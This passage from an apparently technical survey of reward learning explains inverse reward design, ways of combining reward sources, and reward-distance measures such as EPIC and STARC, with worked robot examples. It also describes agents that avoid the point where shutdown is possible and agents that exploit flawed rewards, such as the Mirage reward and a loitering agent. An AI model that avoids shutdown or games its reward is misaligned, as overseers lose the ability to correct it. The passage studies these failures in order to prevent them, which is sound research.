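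If a separate mechanism forces the agent to obey the shutdown order, the person can recommend the safe action and stop the agent if it disobeys. This earns 1 point with a working agent and nothing with a faulty one, or 0.9 points on average. But the faulty agent avoids the place where shutdown is possible if it can. A large reward for shutting down makes working agents shut down too. A reward exactly equal to what the agent would otherwise expect to earn from that point on works if avoiding shutdown slightly lowers the agent's total reward, but fails if avoiding it slightly raises the total.

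Carey therefore argues for a small shutdown module, ideally with verified code, that works even if the reward, the prior or the list of actions is wrong. The rest of the system must also have no incentive to disable it. Carey thinks such a design is feasible but does not provide one.

### What the remedies can correct

A broader prior gives more rewards a nonzero probability and lets contrary data take effect sooner. This helps if the old prior was too narrow or too strong, but it cannot add a feature that nobody listed. If no demonstrator met mud, a broader prior leaves the engineer's value for mud unchanged but represents how uncertain that value is. An agent that plans for several plausible weights can then avoid mud as a precaution. Inverse reward design produces this kind of uncertainty by treating the hand-written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted. A broader prior also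 increases the variance of the weights that the engineer got right.

Adding spare features lets the learner represent rewards that the prior would otherwise exclude. Milli and colleagues' simulations suggest that including too many features is much safer than including too few. However, a new feature usually starts with a weight of zero, and the weight stays at zero if the demonstrations contain no information about that feature. Adding mud to the list, for example, does nothing for a robot trained in the paved town. A reward with many features can also explain almost any single demonstration, which makes it harder for Bobu and colleagues' check to detect that something is still missing.

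In case the list of features is still incomplete, Milli and colleagues propose a trial period in which the robot obeys every order. Meanwhile, it checks how often a reward fitted to a single order would have led it to follow that order. If the rate is clearly below 100%, features are probably missing and the robot keeps obeying. With a trial of ten orders, this improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them otherwise. The test requires fitting without a prior, so a robot that uses a hand-designed reward as its prior would need a second fit for the test.

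Carey points out that other errors can pass such a test. Suppose the robot's model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and the robot always performs the bad version. The robot's predictions look perfect whenever the person orders the good action, but after the trial period it performs the bad one every time.

Letting the prior decay solves the problem of a prior that keeps its weight, but how it decays matters. A Gaussian prior loses influence only where the data are informative. Multiplying the whole hand-designed reward by a shrinking factor also weakens the parts that the data can't replace. If the factor has reached 0.1 after a thousand trips in the paved town, a correct mud weight of −1 has become −0.1, even though none of those trips provided evidence about mud. Decay doesn't help with gravel either, as long as the robot never goes on it.

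The robot can learn more about mud and gravel by asking for demonstrations on a muddy site, or by showing people a simulated trip over gravel and asking whether it is better than the paved route. Posterior uncertainty can suggest which questions to ask, because the weight for mud is still as uncertain as it was at the start. The answers have little effect if a fixed limit on the correction keeps the weight from moving far enough. If mud is not on its list of features, the robot cannot ask about mud directly and depends on corrections that its features cannot explain, which people can give only after it has driven into the mud.

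## Treating the hand-designed reward as evidence of what the designer wanted

An engineer who never tested a robot on mud may leave mud's weight at zero without having decided that mud is harmless. A Gaussian prior centred on the engineer's reward counts that zero as much as a weight the engineer tuned for weeks. The alternative is to infer which true rewards could have led a competent engineer to write the reward they wrote.

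*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) infers the true reward from the one the designer wrote. It assumes that designers pick a reward that produces good behaviour in the environments they have in mind, which is roughly what happens when engineers adjust a reward by trial and error. The written reward is therefore evidence about the true one only to the extent that those environments could have exposed a difference between the two.

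### What a written reward reveals

Let $w_0$ be the weights the engineer wrote and $w$ the true ones. Let $\bar f(w_0)$ be the average feature totals of an agent that maximises $w_0$ in the design environment. Inverse reward design (IRD) makes the probability of writing $w_0$

$$P(w_0 \mid w) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^\top \bar f(w_0)\right)}{\sum_{w'} \exp\left(\beta\, w^\top \bar f(w')\right)}$$

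where the sum covers every reward the engineer could have written. The product $w^\top \bar f(w_0)$ is the true return of the behaviour that $w_0$ produces, and $\beta$ is how reliably the engineer finds a reward with a high one. Multiplying by a prior $P(w)$ over true rewards and rescaling gives the posterior. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the rewards an engineer can write and the possible true rewards need not be the same set. The engineer might set three weights when the truth needs thirty.

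*Inverse Reward Design* uses the example of a robot that has to reach a target, should prefer dirt to grass, and later meets lava, which its designer never considered. Suppose the design map offers a route of 10 cells, four of them grass, and a route of 14 cells, all dirt. The designer's reward deducts one point for each cell and two more for each grass cell, so the routes score −18 and −14 and the robot takes the dirt route. Without the grass deduction, it would have crossed the grass. To keep the sum short, suppose the designer considered only these two rewards, with and without the grass deduction, and set $\beta$ to 1.

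If the true weight of grass is 0, the probability that the engineer would write −2 is only 2%. If the true weight is −2, the probability is 98%, and if it is −3, almost 100%. When the three true weights start out equally probable, their posterior probabilities are about 1%, 49% and 50%. Although the engineer wrote −2, −3 is about as plausible, because both weights lead to the same route on this map and the engineer had no reason to notice the difference.

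Lava appears on neither route, so the posterior over its reward is the same as the prior, as with mud in the paved town. Suppose that prior gives equal probability to −10, 0 and 10. The robot then reaches a map where the 10-cell route crosses one cell of lava and the 14-cell route is all dirt. The engineer's reward gives these routes −10 and −14, so a robot that takes it literally drives into the lava. A robot that uses IRD is still uncertain whether lava's reward is −10, 0 or 10.

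If the robot used a Gaussian prior centred on the engineer's lava weight of 0, with a standard deviation of 1, a weight of −10 would be ten standard deviations from the mean. A robot that allowed for a lava weight of −2 would still expect the lava route to score −12 and would take it. A larger standard deviation for every weight would also make the robot unsure about grass and distance, which the engineer did test. IRD stays uncertain only about what the engineer could not learn from the design map.

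### The cost of considering every other reward

The sum in the denominator makes the posterior hard to compute. The sum depends on $w$, so it does not cancel when the learner compares two candidates for the true reward. Each term also requires solving a planning problem to find how an agent with that reward would behave. With six weights and ten possible values for each, the sum has a million terms.

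Leaving out the sum would give wrong answers. A true reward that added 100 points to every route would look far more probable, although it explains the engineer's choice no better. Including the sum cancels this advantage because the sum grows by the same factor.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One uses a random sample of the rewards the engineer could have written. The other replaces the sum over rewards with the sum over trajectories from maximum-entropy IRL, raised to the power $\beta$:

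$$P(w \mid w_0) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^\top \bar f(w_0)\right)}{Z(w)^\beta}\,P(w)$$

This is the posterior that IRL would produce from $\beta$ demonstrations with average feature totals $\bar f(w_0)$. The learner runs an agent with the engineer's reward on the design map, records its behavior, and treats the recording as $\beta$ expert demonstrations. A more reliable engineer's reward counts as more demonstrations, so $\beta$ sets the strength of the prior.

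### Planning with several possible rewards

Uncertainty about lava changes nothing by itself. If the robot maximises its average reward, it uses the average lava weight, which is zero in the example, and drives through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore drew a set of weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ from the posterior and planned for the worst of them at each step:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi} \sum_{s \in \xi} \min_i\, w_i^\top f(s)$$

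In the example, the lava route now scores −20 and the dirt route −14, so the robot takes the detour. Using a single worst reward for the whole trajectory was less robust, probably because one sampled reward then has to give a pessimistic value to every type of cell at once, and a small sample may not contain such a reward.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, whose feature values are subtracted from those of every option. The subtraction does not change which of two options is better on average, but it can change which has the better worst case. If it sets all of one option's features to zero, that option scores zero under every reward, and the robot picks it unless the other is better under all of them. Using the starting state as the reference therefore makes an uncertain robot tend to stay where it is. The reference that worked best was the average behaviour on the design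 map, which suits tests where the robot can still find a route similar to those on that map.

### The Lavaland experiments

The tests took place in a grid world called Lavaland. Design maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The tests measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava.

In the easiest version, the robot had a feature for each terrain, including lava. Another version imitated reward hacking with two sensors whose readings matched on every design map. On the test maps, one sensor gave lava the same reading as the target, and the other gave it the same reading as grass. The engineer's weights might rely on either sensor, and the design maps cannot show which one is right. A robot that plans for the worst case heads for a target that both sensors detect.

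The harder versions had no lava feature. For each cell, the robot observed 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain. The engineer wanted a reward of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and fitted a linear reward to 1,000 example cells. None of these cells were lava, so the fitted reward gave lava an arbitrary value.

A robot using IRD with risk-averse planning entered lava less often than one that maximised the engineer's reward, both with terrain features and with the 50 raw numbers. The paper gives the rates only in a chart. All methods did much worse when the engineer's reward depended on a classifier that sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target. The classifier often mistook at least one lava cell for the target, and the robot had to estimate its uncertainty from terrain the classifier had already labelled.

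The measure favours caution, since a robot that never moved would get a perfect score. The comparison also changed the inference and the planning together, so it does not show how much of the gain would have come from a cautious planner with just a crude list of unfamiliar cells. The researchers chose the planning method in a preliminary comparison on the same kinds of tasks, which probably inflates the results a little.

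### Adding demonstrations to the posterior

An IRD posterior can serve as the prior for IRL. If the engineer's choice and the demonstrations $D$ are independent given the true reward, then

$$P(w \mid w_0, D) \propto P(D \mid w)\,P(w_0 \mid w)\,P(w)$$

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) chains sources in this way, though its sources are demonstrations followed by preference comparisons. The paper proves that a robot gains the most information by using passively collected data first and asking questions afterwards. A hand-designed reward is available before the robot asks any questions, so it fits naturally at the start of such a chain.

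In the grass example, suppose a demonstrator avoids a shortcut over four grass cells by taking a detour with a distance penalty 10 points larger. The probability of this choice is 12% if the grass weight is −2 and 88% if it is −3, so one demonstration raises the probability of −3 from 50% to 88%. Under a Gaussian prior centred on −2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the same demonstration would only have made the two weights equally probable. If a demonstrator takes the 14-cell route around the lava, the probability that lava carries a 10-point penalty rises from a third to 98%.

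The advantage disappears if the engineer was right for reasons the design map could not show. If the engineer had read in a manual that grass carries a penalty of exactly 2 points, IRD would discard that useful knowledge. The independence assumption can fail too, for instance if the engineer also gave the demonstrations.

### Searching for maps that expose the mistakes

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, use the same posterior to decide what the engineer should look at next. Their program looks for situations where the reward fails during development, so that the engineer does not have to come across them by chance. It scores each candidate environment $M$ by how much the engineer's next reward would reduce the uncertainty about the true one:

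$$\text{gain}(M) = H(w \mid \text{rewards so far}) - \mathbb{E}\left[H(w \mid \text{rewards so far and the one for } M)\right]$$

$H$ is the entropy, which is high when many true rewards remain plausible. A map on which grass weights of −2 and −3 lead to different routes would score well, and one that repeats the original choice would score near zero. The engineer then writes either a reward that works on all maps so far or one for the new map alone. Earlier research found that writing a reward for a single map was easier. To keep the calculation manageable, the program looks only one step ahead and assumes that the engineer's next reward will be exactly right.

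They tested this on a simulated car that has to merge into the leftmost lane among other cars and traffic cones. The reward had six features. With simulated designers and six different starting environments, the method led to better rewards than proposing random environments or the most crowded ones. Some of the most useful environments looked easy, such as a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, where the car crashed.

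They also asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds. The researchers counted violations of seven criteria on new roads, including collisions, driving off the track and stopping. Rewards from the proposed environments caused the fewest violations on average. In several of the environments that experts rated as the clearest failures, the car narrowly missed something but violated none of the seven criteria, so a test suite that only counted violations would have passed those rewards.

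If the engineer discovers a missing feature, the program can add it and reinterpret every earlier reward. Those rewards gave the new feature no weight, but IRD counts this as evidence only if the feature could have affected behaviour on the earlier maps. The method still needs development environments that resemble those the car will encounter, because the program cannot propose a map with lava if none of them contains it.

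### Adding an inferred reward to a written one

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) compared centering a Gaussian prior on the hand-designed reward with simply adding that reward to the inferred one. Instead of learning from demonstrations or comparisons, the robot looks at the room in which it starts and infers what the person living there must have cared about. If a vase stands intact in the middle of a busy room, the person has probably been walking around it. The method applies maximum causal entropy IRL to all the histories that could have produced the present state.

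The engineer's reward is only for reaching a purple door. Shah and colleagues combined it with the inferred reward in two ways. The *additive* method infers the person's reward separately, then adds the engineer's reward. The *Bayesian* method infers the person's reward using a Gaussian prior centred on the engineer's reward, and uses the result as the final reward.

The additive method infers a reward without using the engineer's reward, then adds the two. If both deduct a point for a broken vase, the sum deducts two. The learned corrections described earlier avoid this double counting because they fit the sum to the data, so the correction shrinks wherever the engineer's reward already explains the behaviour.

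Shah and colleagues tested both methods in three small grid worlds, with different amounts of randomness in the robot's choices. They varied the standard deviation of the prior and measured how much of the best possible true return the robot earned. The two methods performed very similarly, though the additive one was perhaps slightly more robust. The additive method also works when the two rewards use different features.

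They doubt that the Gaussian prior is the more principled choice in their setting. A person who has arranged a room to their liking usually gives a robot a task because they want something in it to change, so the written reward will differ predictably from the one that explains the room's present state. A prior that expects the two rewards to be similar therefore makes a false assumption. This objection is weaker for ordinary demonstrations, where the expert performs the same task the engineer described.

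The inferred reward also had the usual gap when the vase stood far from any path the person would have taken. The method gave broken vases a weight near zero, and the robot broke the vase on its way to the door. If the robot was unsure where the person had started, it considered more possible paths, including some that passed the vase, so it avoided the vase.

### When the sources contradict each other

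Multiplying likelihoods is the right way to combine sources whose models are correct. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) explains how this fails when one of the models is wrong. If Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always chooses cake, a method that learns from her statements confidently infers that she prefers toast, and one that learns from her choices confidently infers that she prefers cake. Every possible reward is then very improbable under at least one of the methods, and rescaling the product selects whichever reward happens to be least improbable.

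With Gaussian errors, the posterior can be misleadingly precise when the two sources disagree. Suppose the engineer's reward puts a weight at 0 and the demonstrations put it at 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. The product is a Gaussian centred on 5 with a standard deviation of 0.71. Both original values are seven standard deviations from that centre, so the posterior all but rules them out, even though one of them may be right. The standard deviation would also be 0.71 if the sources had agreed perfectly, so it doesn't reflect the conflict.

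Krasheninnikov and colleagues prefer to fall back on a broader distribution over rewards until the agent can learn more. In their example, an assistant can book a nine-hour flight for $1, five hours for $2, two hours for $6 or one hour for $9. Alice said she wants the shortest flight, but she has usually bought cheap ones. Averaging the reward based on what she said with the one based on her purchases selects the five-hour flight. A distribution that includes every trade-off between the two rewards makes all four flights plausible, which gives the assistant a reason to ask her.

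Their method, *Multitask Inverse Reward Design* (MIRD), mixes behaviours instead of weights:

1. Draw a random proportion $b$ between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of trajectories, a share $b$ of them from an agent that maximises one reward and the rest from an agent that maximises the other.
3. Use IRL to find a single reward that explains the whole set.
4. Repeat to build up a distribution of rewards.

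Each resulting reward leads to average feature totals between those of the two originals. So if the true reward is linear in the features, an agent that follows any of these rewards earns at least as much true return as it would with the worse of the two originals. This assumes that the agent chooses actions as randomly as the simulated agents do.

The drawback of this guarantee is that if both original rewards lead to the same wrong behaviour, every reward in the distribution does too. A variant called MIRD-IF builds every reward that can be made by taking each weight from one original or the other, then mixes the behaviours they produce. This helps if each original has a few wrong weights in different places. If the originals differ on ten weights, MIRD-IF has to build 1,024 rewards.

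The experiment compared the methods in a grid-world kitchen, with five random seeds. The agent can turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or toast, and it can't undo any of these steps. It avoids actions that would prevent it from pursuing any of the plausible rewards later.

| Rewards to combine | MIRD | MIRD-IF | Gaussian product | Sum of the rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 for cake or 3 for toast, and both give 1 for pasta | Makes dough | Keeps the flour | Keeps the flour | Makes cake or toast |
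| Both favour cake | Makes cake | Makes cake | Does not make cake | Makes cake |

Neither original reward in the top row would lead an agent to make pasta, so MIRD drops that option. MIRD-IF allows for both the 3 points for cake and the 3 points for toast being mistakes, in which case pasta would be best. Which method is right here depends on which mistakes are likely, and the experiment cannot show that.

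In the bottom row, the Gaussian product gave cake an average weight of 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.71, which left a 22% chance that the true weight was negative. The agent held back even though both sources gave cake a positive weight. The same method can thus be overconfident when the sources conflict strongly and too hesitant when they differ slightly, because its uncertainty depends only on standard deviations chosen beforehand.

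In another test, one reward function gave a positive weight only to toast, and the other gave a smaller positive weight only to cake. Adding the two together always led the agent to make toast. MIRD and MIRD-IF were the best at getting the agent to make dough and stop there, although it sometimes did nothing because the IRL step can produce a negative weight for dough.

These environments are tiny and have known rules, and each sample from the distribution requires a full run of IRL. MIRD also loses much of IRD's benefit in new environments. For example, if neither simulated agent can encounter lava and the IRL step starts from zero, every reward in the distribution gives lava a weight of zero.

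### If the model of the designer is wrong

IRD depends on knowing which environments the designer had in mind. Suppose the learner assumes that the engineer tested the robot on the map with lava, when nobody did. The engineer's zero then counts as evidence that lava is harmless, since a competent engineer would have noticed the robot driving into something that carries a 10-point penalty. In the example, the probability that lava carries this penalty falls from a third to about 0.1%. The learner ends up more confident in the wrong conclusion than it would have been with a Gaussian prior.

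The model also assumes that the designer saw good behaviour. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a mistake that breaks this assumption, rewarding a step towards the goal as well as the goal itself. In its main example, an agent that reaches the goal collects a large reward but must then wait a long time before it can reach the goal again. Even a small reward for the intermediate step can therefore make staying there worth more on average than pursuing the goal. A designer who watches the agent will see it loitering and fix the reward, but if the designer submits an untested draft, IRD treats the loitering as a demonstration of what the designer wanted.

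Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their error model is simple and leaves out systematic mistakes. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes another factor, *specification uncertainty*. Designers with almost no time are unsure which written reward expresses their preferences, although with enough time they could in principle write it down. IRD could account for this by using a lower $\beta$ for a hurried draft. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models the written reward as independent of the environment given the true reward. That may suit a reward written before any testing, but it excludes the case where an engineer edits the reward after watching the agent in the environment.

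One of the referees of *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) asked where the prior over true rewards should come from, which the paper leaves open. The choice matters most for the features that IRD is meant to handle. IRD doesn't treat the engineer's zero for lava as final, but someone still has to decide how bad an unfamiliar feature could be. If the prior had allowed values of −1, 0 and 1 for lava instead of −10, 0 and 10, the worst case for the lava route would have been −11, and the cautious robot would have driven into the lava.

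Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues correct a reward using preference comparisons, which don't require a model of the designer. Collecting comparisons takes human time, but they can show that a tested reward is wrong, which inverse reward design (IRD) alone cannot do.

Computation limits all of these methods. He and Dragan's program must compute a plan for every pairing of a sampled reward with a candidate environment, so 500 rewards and 100 environments would take 50,000 plans per round. They made this feasible by running many plans in parallel, which requires a simulator and a reward that the planner can differentiate.

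### How cautious the agent should be

A robot that avoids lava because it has never seen any will also avoid a pot of gold if gold is unfamiliar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought the robot would use its uncertainty better by asking the designer, and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines such questions with cautious planning. The robot must still decide how much reward to give up for safety while it waits for an answer.

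Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a rule that can be more or less cautious. They work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on a reward learned from people's judgements, but the formula applies to any uncertain reward $r$:

$$\tilde r = -\kappa \log \mathbb{E}\left[\exp(-r/\kappa)\right]$$

A very large $\kappa$ gives the average reward, and a $\kappa$ near zero gives the worst case. For lava weights of −10, 0 and 10, setting $\kappa$ to 5 gives an effective weight of −5.2, so the robot takes the detour, which loses only 4 points. With $\kappa$ at 10, the effective weight is −3.1 and the robot drives through the lava. In language-model training, $\kappa$ is the strength of the penalty for diverging from the existing model, but a robot designer would have to choose it some other way.

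Other recent methods limit the harm from a flawed reward without inferring what the designer wanted. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) considers true rewards that have a given correlation with the hand-designed one over the behaviour of a reference policy, and optimises for the worst of them. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) weakens the agent's learning updates where the hand-designed reward is likely to be far from the true one. However, if the reference policy never goes near lava, the correlation contains no information about lava, so an agent that relies on it has to allow for very bad outcomes there or stay close to the reference policy's behaviour.

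## Reading and checking a reward made of a prior and a correction

A hand-designed reward is usually short enough to read in full. If the learner keeps it and adds a correction, a reviewer can start from the reward they already know and look only at the changes learned from human data.

### What a correction reveals

Suppose the engineer's reward for the delivery robot has three features, and people then demonstrate deliveries by steering the robot themselves.

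| Feature | Engineer's weight | Correction | Learned weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each metre travelled | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Each metre of gravel | −0.2 | +0.18 | −0.02 |
| Each close pass of a pedestrian | −2 | 0 | −2 |

Only the gravel weight changed, so a reviewer can see that the demonstrators treated gravel as nearly harmless. The reviewer can also calculate how this changes the robot's route. Under the engineer's reward, the 120-metre paved path scored 6 points higher than the 60-metre gravel one. Under the learned reward, the paved path scores −12 and the gravel path −7.2, so the robot will now take the gravel path.

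The reviewer can then ask whether the engineer or the demonstrators were right about gravel. If the demonstrators steered a model with larger wheels than the one the company will deploy, the engineer's weight was better and the reviewer should restore it. If the reward had been learned from scratch, the reviewer would see three unfamiliar numbers and might not notice the disagreement.

Corrections of zero are harder to interpret. The distance weight may be unchanged because the demonstrations confirmed it, while the pedestrian weight may be unchanged because no demonstrator met a pedestrian. Listing each weight's standard deviation before and after learning distinguishes the two cases. If the standard deviation of the distance weight fell from 0.05 to 0.01, the data supported that weight. If the standard deviation of the pedestrian weight is still 1, its starting value, the demonstrations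 provided no information about it.

A correction can also be spread over too many features. Suppose the reward has a fourth feature for metres inside a park, with a prior weight of zero, and that in the town where people gave demonstrations the gravel paths are exactly the park paths. A Gaussian prior with equal variances then splits the change of 0.18, adding 0.09 to each of the two weights. In that town the robot behaves as it did without the fourth feature. In a town with paved park paths, a metre in the park loses the robot only 0.01 points, so it will drive almost ten metres through a park to avoid one metre of street. Penalising the absolute size of each change instead of its square tends to leave most weights untouched, which gives a shorter list to review. But it doesn't help here, because neither the data nor the penalty determines which of the two weights should change.

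### Corrections that nobody can read

A neural correction is as hard to read as any other neural network. A reviewer can test the one in *Residual Reward Models* in chosen situations but cannot check it term by term. Its limit of 1 point per step helps only a little, because if the delivery robot moves one metre per step, the correction can still be ten times as large as the engineer's penalty for distance.

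The prior, which is the readable part, can then be misleading. Anyone who read only Cao and colleagues' reversed prior would have expected the robot to avoid the button it learned to press. That correction was helpful, but a harmful correction to a sensible prior would be just as hard to notice.

People may also trust a correction simply because it came from human feedback. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) warns that users may assume an updated policy is an improvement, because a few trajectories don't show how it will behave in other situations. The paper includes this concern as part of its motivation and doesn't measure the effect.

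### Large changes without effect, and small ones with

Even when a correction is readable, its size is a poor measure of how much it changes the best policy. Doubling every weight in the delivery robot's reward changes the pedestrian weight by 2 points but leaves the best policy the same. If the distance weight rises by only 0.11, from −0.1 to +0.01, the robot earns points for driving, so it will delay its arrival as long as it can.

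Potential-based shaping can also add large numbers without changing the best policy. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance that ignores both scale and shaping, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first converts each reward into a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\left(m(s') - \bar m\right)$$

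Here $m(s)$ is the average reward in state $s$ for a random action and a random next state, and $\bar m$ is the average of $m$ over all states. Suppose a correction consists only of shaping, with a potential of 0 at the depot, 10 at the destination and a discount factor of 0.9. It adds 9 points for driving to the destination, −10 for driving back, 0 for staying at the depot and −1 for staying at the destination. With both next states equally likely, the average reward is 4.5 from the depot, −5.5 from the destination and −0.5 overall. For the drive to the destination, the standard form is

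$$9 - 4.5 + 0.9 \times (-5.5 + 0.5) = 0$$

The other three transitions also come out at zero, so the correction disappears.

EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards over a sample of transitions and converts it into a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

An engineer can compute the EPIC distance between the hand-designed reward and the corrected one without knowing the true reward. If the distance is close to zero, the correction has mostly changed the reward's scale or shaping, at least on the sampled transitions. If it is large, reading the prior is a poor way to understand the sum. The distance does not show which reward is better.

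### What EPIC can miss

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits regret, the true return an agent loses by following the best policy for the wrong reward:

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

Here $\lVert R\rVert_2$ is the typical size of the true reward in the sample. $K$ is large if the best policies under the two rewards often make transitions that are rare in the sample. The bound is loose even in the ideal case where $K$ is 1. With a typical reward of 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and a distance of 0.01, it allows a loss of 16 points out of a possible 100.

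Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a simulated maze where an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards with several methods, all trained on artificial data. They also wrote a reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives more reward than the goal does. The table gives each reward's distance from the true reward for two samples of transitions, and the true return of agents trained on it.

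| Reward | Distance, random actions | Distance, random and expert actions | Return, original maze | Return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preference comparisons | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
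| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the learned rewards, a small distance went with good behaviour, even after the researchers moved the wall. Mirage looked almost perfect on a sample from random actions, and its distance was only 0.00005 on a sample from an expert. Neither an expert nor an agent acting at random often goes near the mirage, but an agent trained on Mirage goes straight to it.

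A correction learned from demonstrations could hide the same kind of mistake. If the sample contains no gravel, EPIC gives a distance of zero between the engineer's reward and one with a different gravel weight. The sample should therefore include places a trained agent might reach, even if no demonstrator went there.

The rewards learned from demonstrations with adversarial IRL fail in another way. The agents that trained alongside them did well, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1, but new agents trained from scratch on the finished rewards did very badly. Watching the agent that trained alongside a reward is therefore not enough to check that reward.

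Outside benchmarks, nobody has the true reward to compare a learned reward against. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods or from different data and looking for clusters, since a reward that several methods produce is more likely to be right. But if all the methods start from the same hand-designed reward, their results may agree because they share the engineer's mistake.

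### Later distance measures

EPIC averages rewards over current and next states drawn independently, so the average may include impossible transitions, such as a robot crossing town in one step. A linear reward can handle these, but a neural correction has never been trained on them and may return anything. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) proposes a successor, DARD, which uses the environment's rules to average only over next states that can actually follow the current one.

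Missing transitions cause a related problem. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) shows that if current and next states have different distributions, some shaping remains in EPIC's standard form. This remainder is the same for every transition, so it doesn't affect the correlation. But if a program averages only over recorded transitions, the remainder can vary from state to state, and harmless shaping can look like a real disagreement between the rewards.

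Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) argue in *STARC* that EPIC and DARD compare rewards in the wrong way. Two rewards rank all policies identically if they give each action in each state the same average reward, even if they reward the action's random outcomes differently. EPIC and DARD still count such rewards as different. EPIC's bound also depends on how large the rewards are, even when the agent's choices barely affect its return.

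STARC stands for standardised reward comparison. One version picks any policy $\pi$, such as acting at random, computes its expected return $V^\pi$ from each state, and replaces the reward with

$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\left[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\right]$$

The metric then divides the result by its size and measures the distance between the two rewards. This distance is zero exactly when the rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues prove that, up to constant factors, the distance bounds the worst possible regret from above and below. A small distance therefore guarantees low regret, and a large one means that some choice between policies would lead to high regret.

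"STARC: A General Framework for Quantifying Differences Between Reward Functions" compares 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states each. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the matching version of STARC. In a continuous task with a robot arm, the STARC distance had to be estimated from samples, and two equivalent rewards came out 0.90 apart on a scale from 0 to 2. The estimates still put the other rewards in the expected order, from a similar reward to the exact opposite. Such estimates are useful for ranking several corrections, but not for deciding whether a particular correction is harmless.

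A STARC distance applies to one environment. If the delivery robot moves to a new town, the engineer has to calculate it again with that town's paths.

### Programs with blanks

Another approach keeps the whole reward readable. In *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*, Zhou and Li (2022) have an engineer write the reward as a short program with blanks for the numbers, which are filled in from demonstrations. In one task, an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The program lists the events that matter, and its five blanks are the rewards or penalties for them.

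If picking up the key earns 0.5 points and dropping it loses 0.2, the agent gains 0.3 points each time it does both and may never go to the door. The engineer can rule this out by requiring the two rewards to add up to zero or less. The engineer can also require the reward for reaching the goal to be at least as large as every other reward.

To fill the blanks, the algorithm keeps a Gaussian distribution over their values. In each round, it trains an agent with the most likely values and tries several alternatives. It then shifts the distribution towards values that favour trajectories a neural network cannot distinguish from the demonstrations. Training discourages values that break a constraint but does not rule them out, so the engineer should check the final values, a check that takes a few additions.

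Zhou and Li used ten demonstrations in each of three grid-world tasks. In the two easier tasks, one demonstration worked as well as ten. In the hardest task, six were enough, but results dropped sharply with fewer. The completed programs were also used to train agents in larger versions of the same mazes, where the agents needed less practice than they did with the mazes' default rewards.

The engineer contributes knowledge through the list of events and the constraints. All values that meet the constraints start out equally probable, so the method cannot use the engineer's best guess for a value. It also cannot add an event that the engineer left out, however many demonstrations there are.

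### Symbolic reward machines

*A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machine* (Zhou and Li, 2022) represents the reward as a diagram of stages, such as "looking for the key" and "door unlocked". Each arrow between stages has a condition and a reward. Conditions can depend on the past, for example on how many doors the agent has opened.

In a task with a key hidden in one of several rooms, the researchers first chose the eight rewards by hand. With a simpler diagram that could not count events, the agent had learned nothing after five million steps. With a diagram that could count them, the agent learned something from the same rewards, and it learned more when one reward was changed from 0 to 0.1 and another from 0.1 to 0. The rewards inferred from demonstrations worked best. Anyone could read these rewards, but reading them was not enough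 to find good values.

Zhou and Li's experiments also showed that some of the engineers' constraints were too strict, though they were short and looked sensible. These constraints set relations between rewards, such as requiring two of them to add up to zero or less. Without any constraints, the method failed in two of the three tasks. When Zhou and Li kept only the constraints on whether each number was positive or negative, the agents did about as well in those two tasks as with the full set, and they learned faster in one of them. Zhou and Li conclude that the relational constraints had excluded some good values.

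### Rewards written by a language model

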